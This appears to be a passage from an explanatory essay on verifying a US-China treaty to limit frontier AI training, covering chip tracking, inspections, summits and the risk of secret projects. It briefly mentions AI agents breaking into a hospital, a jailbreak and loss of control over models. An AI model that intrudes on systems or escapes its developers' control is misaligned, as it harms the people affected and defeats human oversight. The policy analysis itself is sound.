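The treaty's weakest part is its procedure for judging a breach. The council acts only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies to judge the other. The treaty lets any member use force on credible evidence of a breach, subject to the council's review afterward. But the military precedents Scher and colleagues cite are attacks on Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a Chinese or American data center could start a nuclear war, so the threat of force is credible mainly against weaker countries.

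### How a speed limit would work

Lifland's other example is Plan A, which his own group, the AI Futures Project, published in July. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep developing AI slowly.

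According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5 percent of AI chips at audited sites. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s. Developers would pause mid-decade, when models were about as capable as human geniuses, so researchers could work on alignment.

A speed limit is harder to administer than a halt. Inspectors enforcing a halt would look for prohibited training. Under Plan A, they would watch legal training of very powerful models, and someone would have to decide when each model was safe enough for work to continue. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all computing but includes no procedure for making decisions.

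This gap matters most when the two governments disagree. Under the draft treaty, a deadlock leaves the ban in place. A speed limit needs an equally clear rule for deadlocks, or the more impatient government will be tempted to go ahead alone.

Amodei wants a looser arrangement, in which the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. This is the third step of the plan he published in September. The controls help protect the American lead, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that the safety talks are another way to hold China back.

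### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Scher and colleagues borrowed much of their treaty from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and 191 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kapoor and Narayanan object that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. But specialized chips are currently a fairly good equivalent for training frontier models, because developers need thousands of them and few factories can make them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a UN scientific advisory board, called computing power one of the most promising things to monitor.

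Once inspectors reach a site, AI chips are harder to check than uranium. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. To find out what it is computing, they may have to see commercial or military secrets.

A finished model is also much easier to smuggle than a bomb. Barnett notes that the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so someone could carry one out of a data center on a portable drive. The computing needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

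Nuclear inspection has also survived several failures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the treaty was negotiated or outside its limits, and no nuclear war followed. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so their system would need to be much more reliable than the nuclear inspection system it copies.

### Bodies that inform and bodies that can order

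No existing institution has the powers in the draft treaty. Most international bodies that deal with AI can only inform governments or bring them together.

| Body | What it does | Whom it can order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarizes research | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses evidence for governments | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Gives governments a place to discuss AI | Nobody |
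| Network of national AI safety institutes | Compares ways of testing models | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Lets the two governments exchange views and warnings | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | Can impose sanctions and authorize force | Any UN member, unless a permanent member vetoes the order |

The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not restrain either country without its consent. The UN scientific panel's September brief on loss of control may persuade governments to act, but the panel can't force them to. The network of safety institutes began in 2024 with American and British members but no Chinese one, so it did not bring together testers from the two leading AI powers.

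Chinese and Western experts work together elsewhere. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, with contributors from companies such as Huawei and universities in Europe. It recommends that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test models before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut systems down. The report does not represent any government's position, but it suggests that experts in both countries could agree on much of what a treaty would require.

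Many governments also have little to build on. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A government that doesn't learn of accidents at its own companies can't warn anyone else about them.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that when Xi visited Washington in September, he called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted restrictions. The two governments still announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

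They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides would use "super intelligence" as the term for AI. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the same agreement but still called the technology artificial intelligence. This difference in wording would matter more in a treaty that had to define what it restricts.

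Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The channel could still help in a crisis. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital in July, the Chinese government might have mistaken the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a prompt explanation could have prevented retaliation. But the US government could not have explained the break-in until OpenAI had traced it.

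Accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, are harder to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported. China said in its account, more broadly but also more vaguely, that the two countries should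 keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported.

It would also be unusually hard to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. An inspector can visit a data center but can't easily confirm that a person approved each strike. A rule about strikes also wouldn't help prevent a company from losing control of a model in its own laboratory.

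### Cheating and slowness

A country could join a treaty and still run a secret AI project. If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors tracked 98.5 percent of them, 300,000 would remain untracked. Working at 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months. They would cost about $400 million at $40,000 each, which a large country could easily afford.

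The percentage of chips that inspectors track therefore matters less than whether anyone can secretly gather 10,000 untracked ones. A cheater would also have to hide the building, its power supply and its staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, so rival spies might notice if a few hundred disappeared into a secret program. Their treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

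These are good reasons to expect inspectors to catch a large project, but nobody knows how small a project they could find. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A more immediate problem is that international agreements take a long time. American and Soviet negotiators worked on the START nuclear treaty on and off for nine years. Plan A estimates that the technology to verify its proposed deal would take one or two years to develop. Even if the two governments in the deal had committed to it in December 2026, the technology might not be ready until the end of 2028, whereas Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of agents in 2027.

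Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. A cruder option, which Barnett describes as a last resort, needs much less new technology. Countries could switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. But they would lose the use of existing AI as well as the ability to train more.

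Companies and national governments will have to act first in emergencies like the June jailbreak and the July break-in, whatever international bodies later decide. No treaty or summit could have dealt with either incident while it was happening.

### Rule by two governments

The draft treaty would extend controls to the whole world but do much less to secure countries' consent to them. Its council would start with two members, compared with 35 on the IAEA's board. Other countries could join the council's discussions only by invitation, and the council could amend the treaty without their votes. Countries that refused to join the treaty would lose access to AI chips.

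Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and that a small council can act quickly. They would let the council add members, but under a consensus rule each new member would gain a veto. Wider representation would therefore make the council slower and easier to block.

The June order, which also cut off customers in allied countries, showed other governments that they could lose access to AI through a decision they had no part in. This gave them a practical reason to want AI that Washington can't switch off. They could train their own models or adopt Chinese ones. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by September Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

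Switzerland had started building its own model well before the order. In 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open model that took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations to train. That is six times the draft treaty's limit, so the treaty would bar the Swiss from training such a model again. Countries that wanted independence from the United States would have to give up much of it to a council run by the United States and China. Some might hoard chips in advance, a risk Barnett also raises, and that would make a treaty harder to verify.

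### The danger of a single authority

An institution that could find every large group of AI chips and forbid research would have enormous power. Defenders of these plans say this power would not extend to ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that Plan A mainly regulates specialized chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, not phones or laptops.

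That is a good answer for most people but not for AI researchers. Under the draft treaty, officials could monitor where they worked, and governments would have to forbid them to teach or publish prohibited methods. The distinction between AI chips and home computers might not last either. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous too if training kept getting cheaper, and they do not want anyone to monitor home computers.

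They also argue that the alternative could concentrate power even more, since whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence might dominate everyone else. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the treaty would create the surveillance long before it prevented the greater danger.

The danger of an international authority also depends on its powers. A body that can only block training is less dangerous than one that builds AI itself or chooses who may have it. The draft treaty would create something close to the first kind, but its technical staff could exempt projects from the training limit if they considered them safe and neither the United States nor China objected. The two governments could therefore agree to favor their own projects. Publishing every exemption and giving other countries a vote on it would make this harder.

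### What would show that verification works

Governments could test most of the proposed methods before signing anything. Harack expects research done now to reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns that discourage countries from accepting it. Four trials would be especially informative:

- **Find hidden chips.** Each government hides several clusters of different sizes in its own territory, and the other tries to find them. The inspectors should reliably find any group of 10,000 chips, and preferably much smaller ones.
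- **Detect forbidden training.** One American and one Chinese data center admit foreign inspectors. The operators secretly train a small model while pretending only to run existing ones. The inspectors pass if they notice without learning the operators' secrets.
- **Account for every chip.** Auditors compare factories' production records with the chips that owners have declared or destroyed. The number missing should be too small to train a dangerous model.
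- **Rehearse an incident.** The two governments use their new channel to respond to an imaginary swarm of agents that is attacking both countries. They measure how long it takes to identify the developer and shut the agents down.

These trials would have to be repeated as chips and training methods improved. If inspectors kept failing to find large clusters, neither Washington nor Beijing would have good reason to trust the other's promise to pause. If inspectors usually found them, fear of cheating would be a much weaker reason to refuse a treaty, though the two governments would still have to agree on how to respond to violations.
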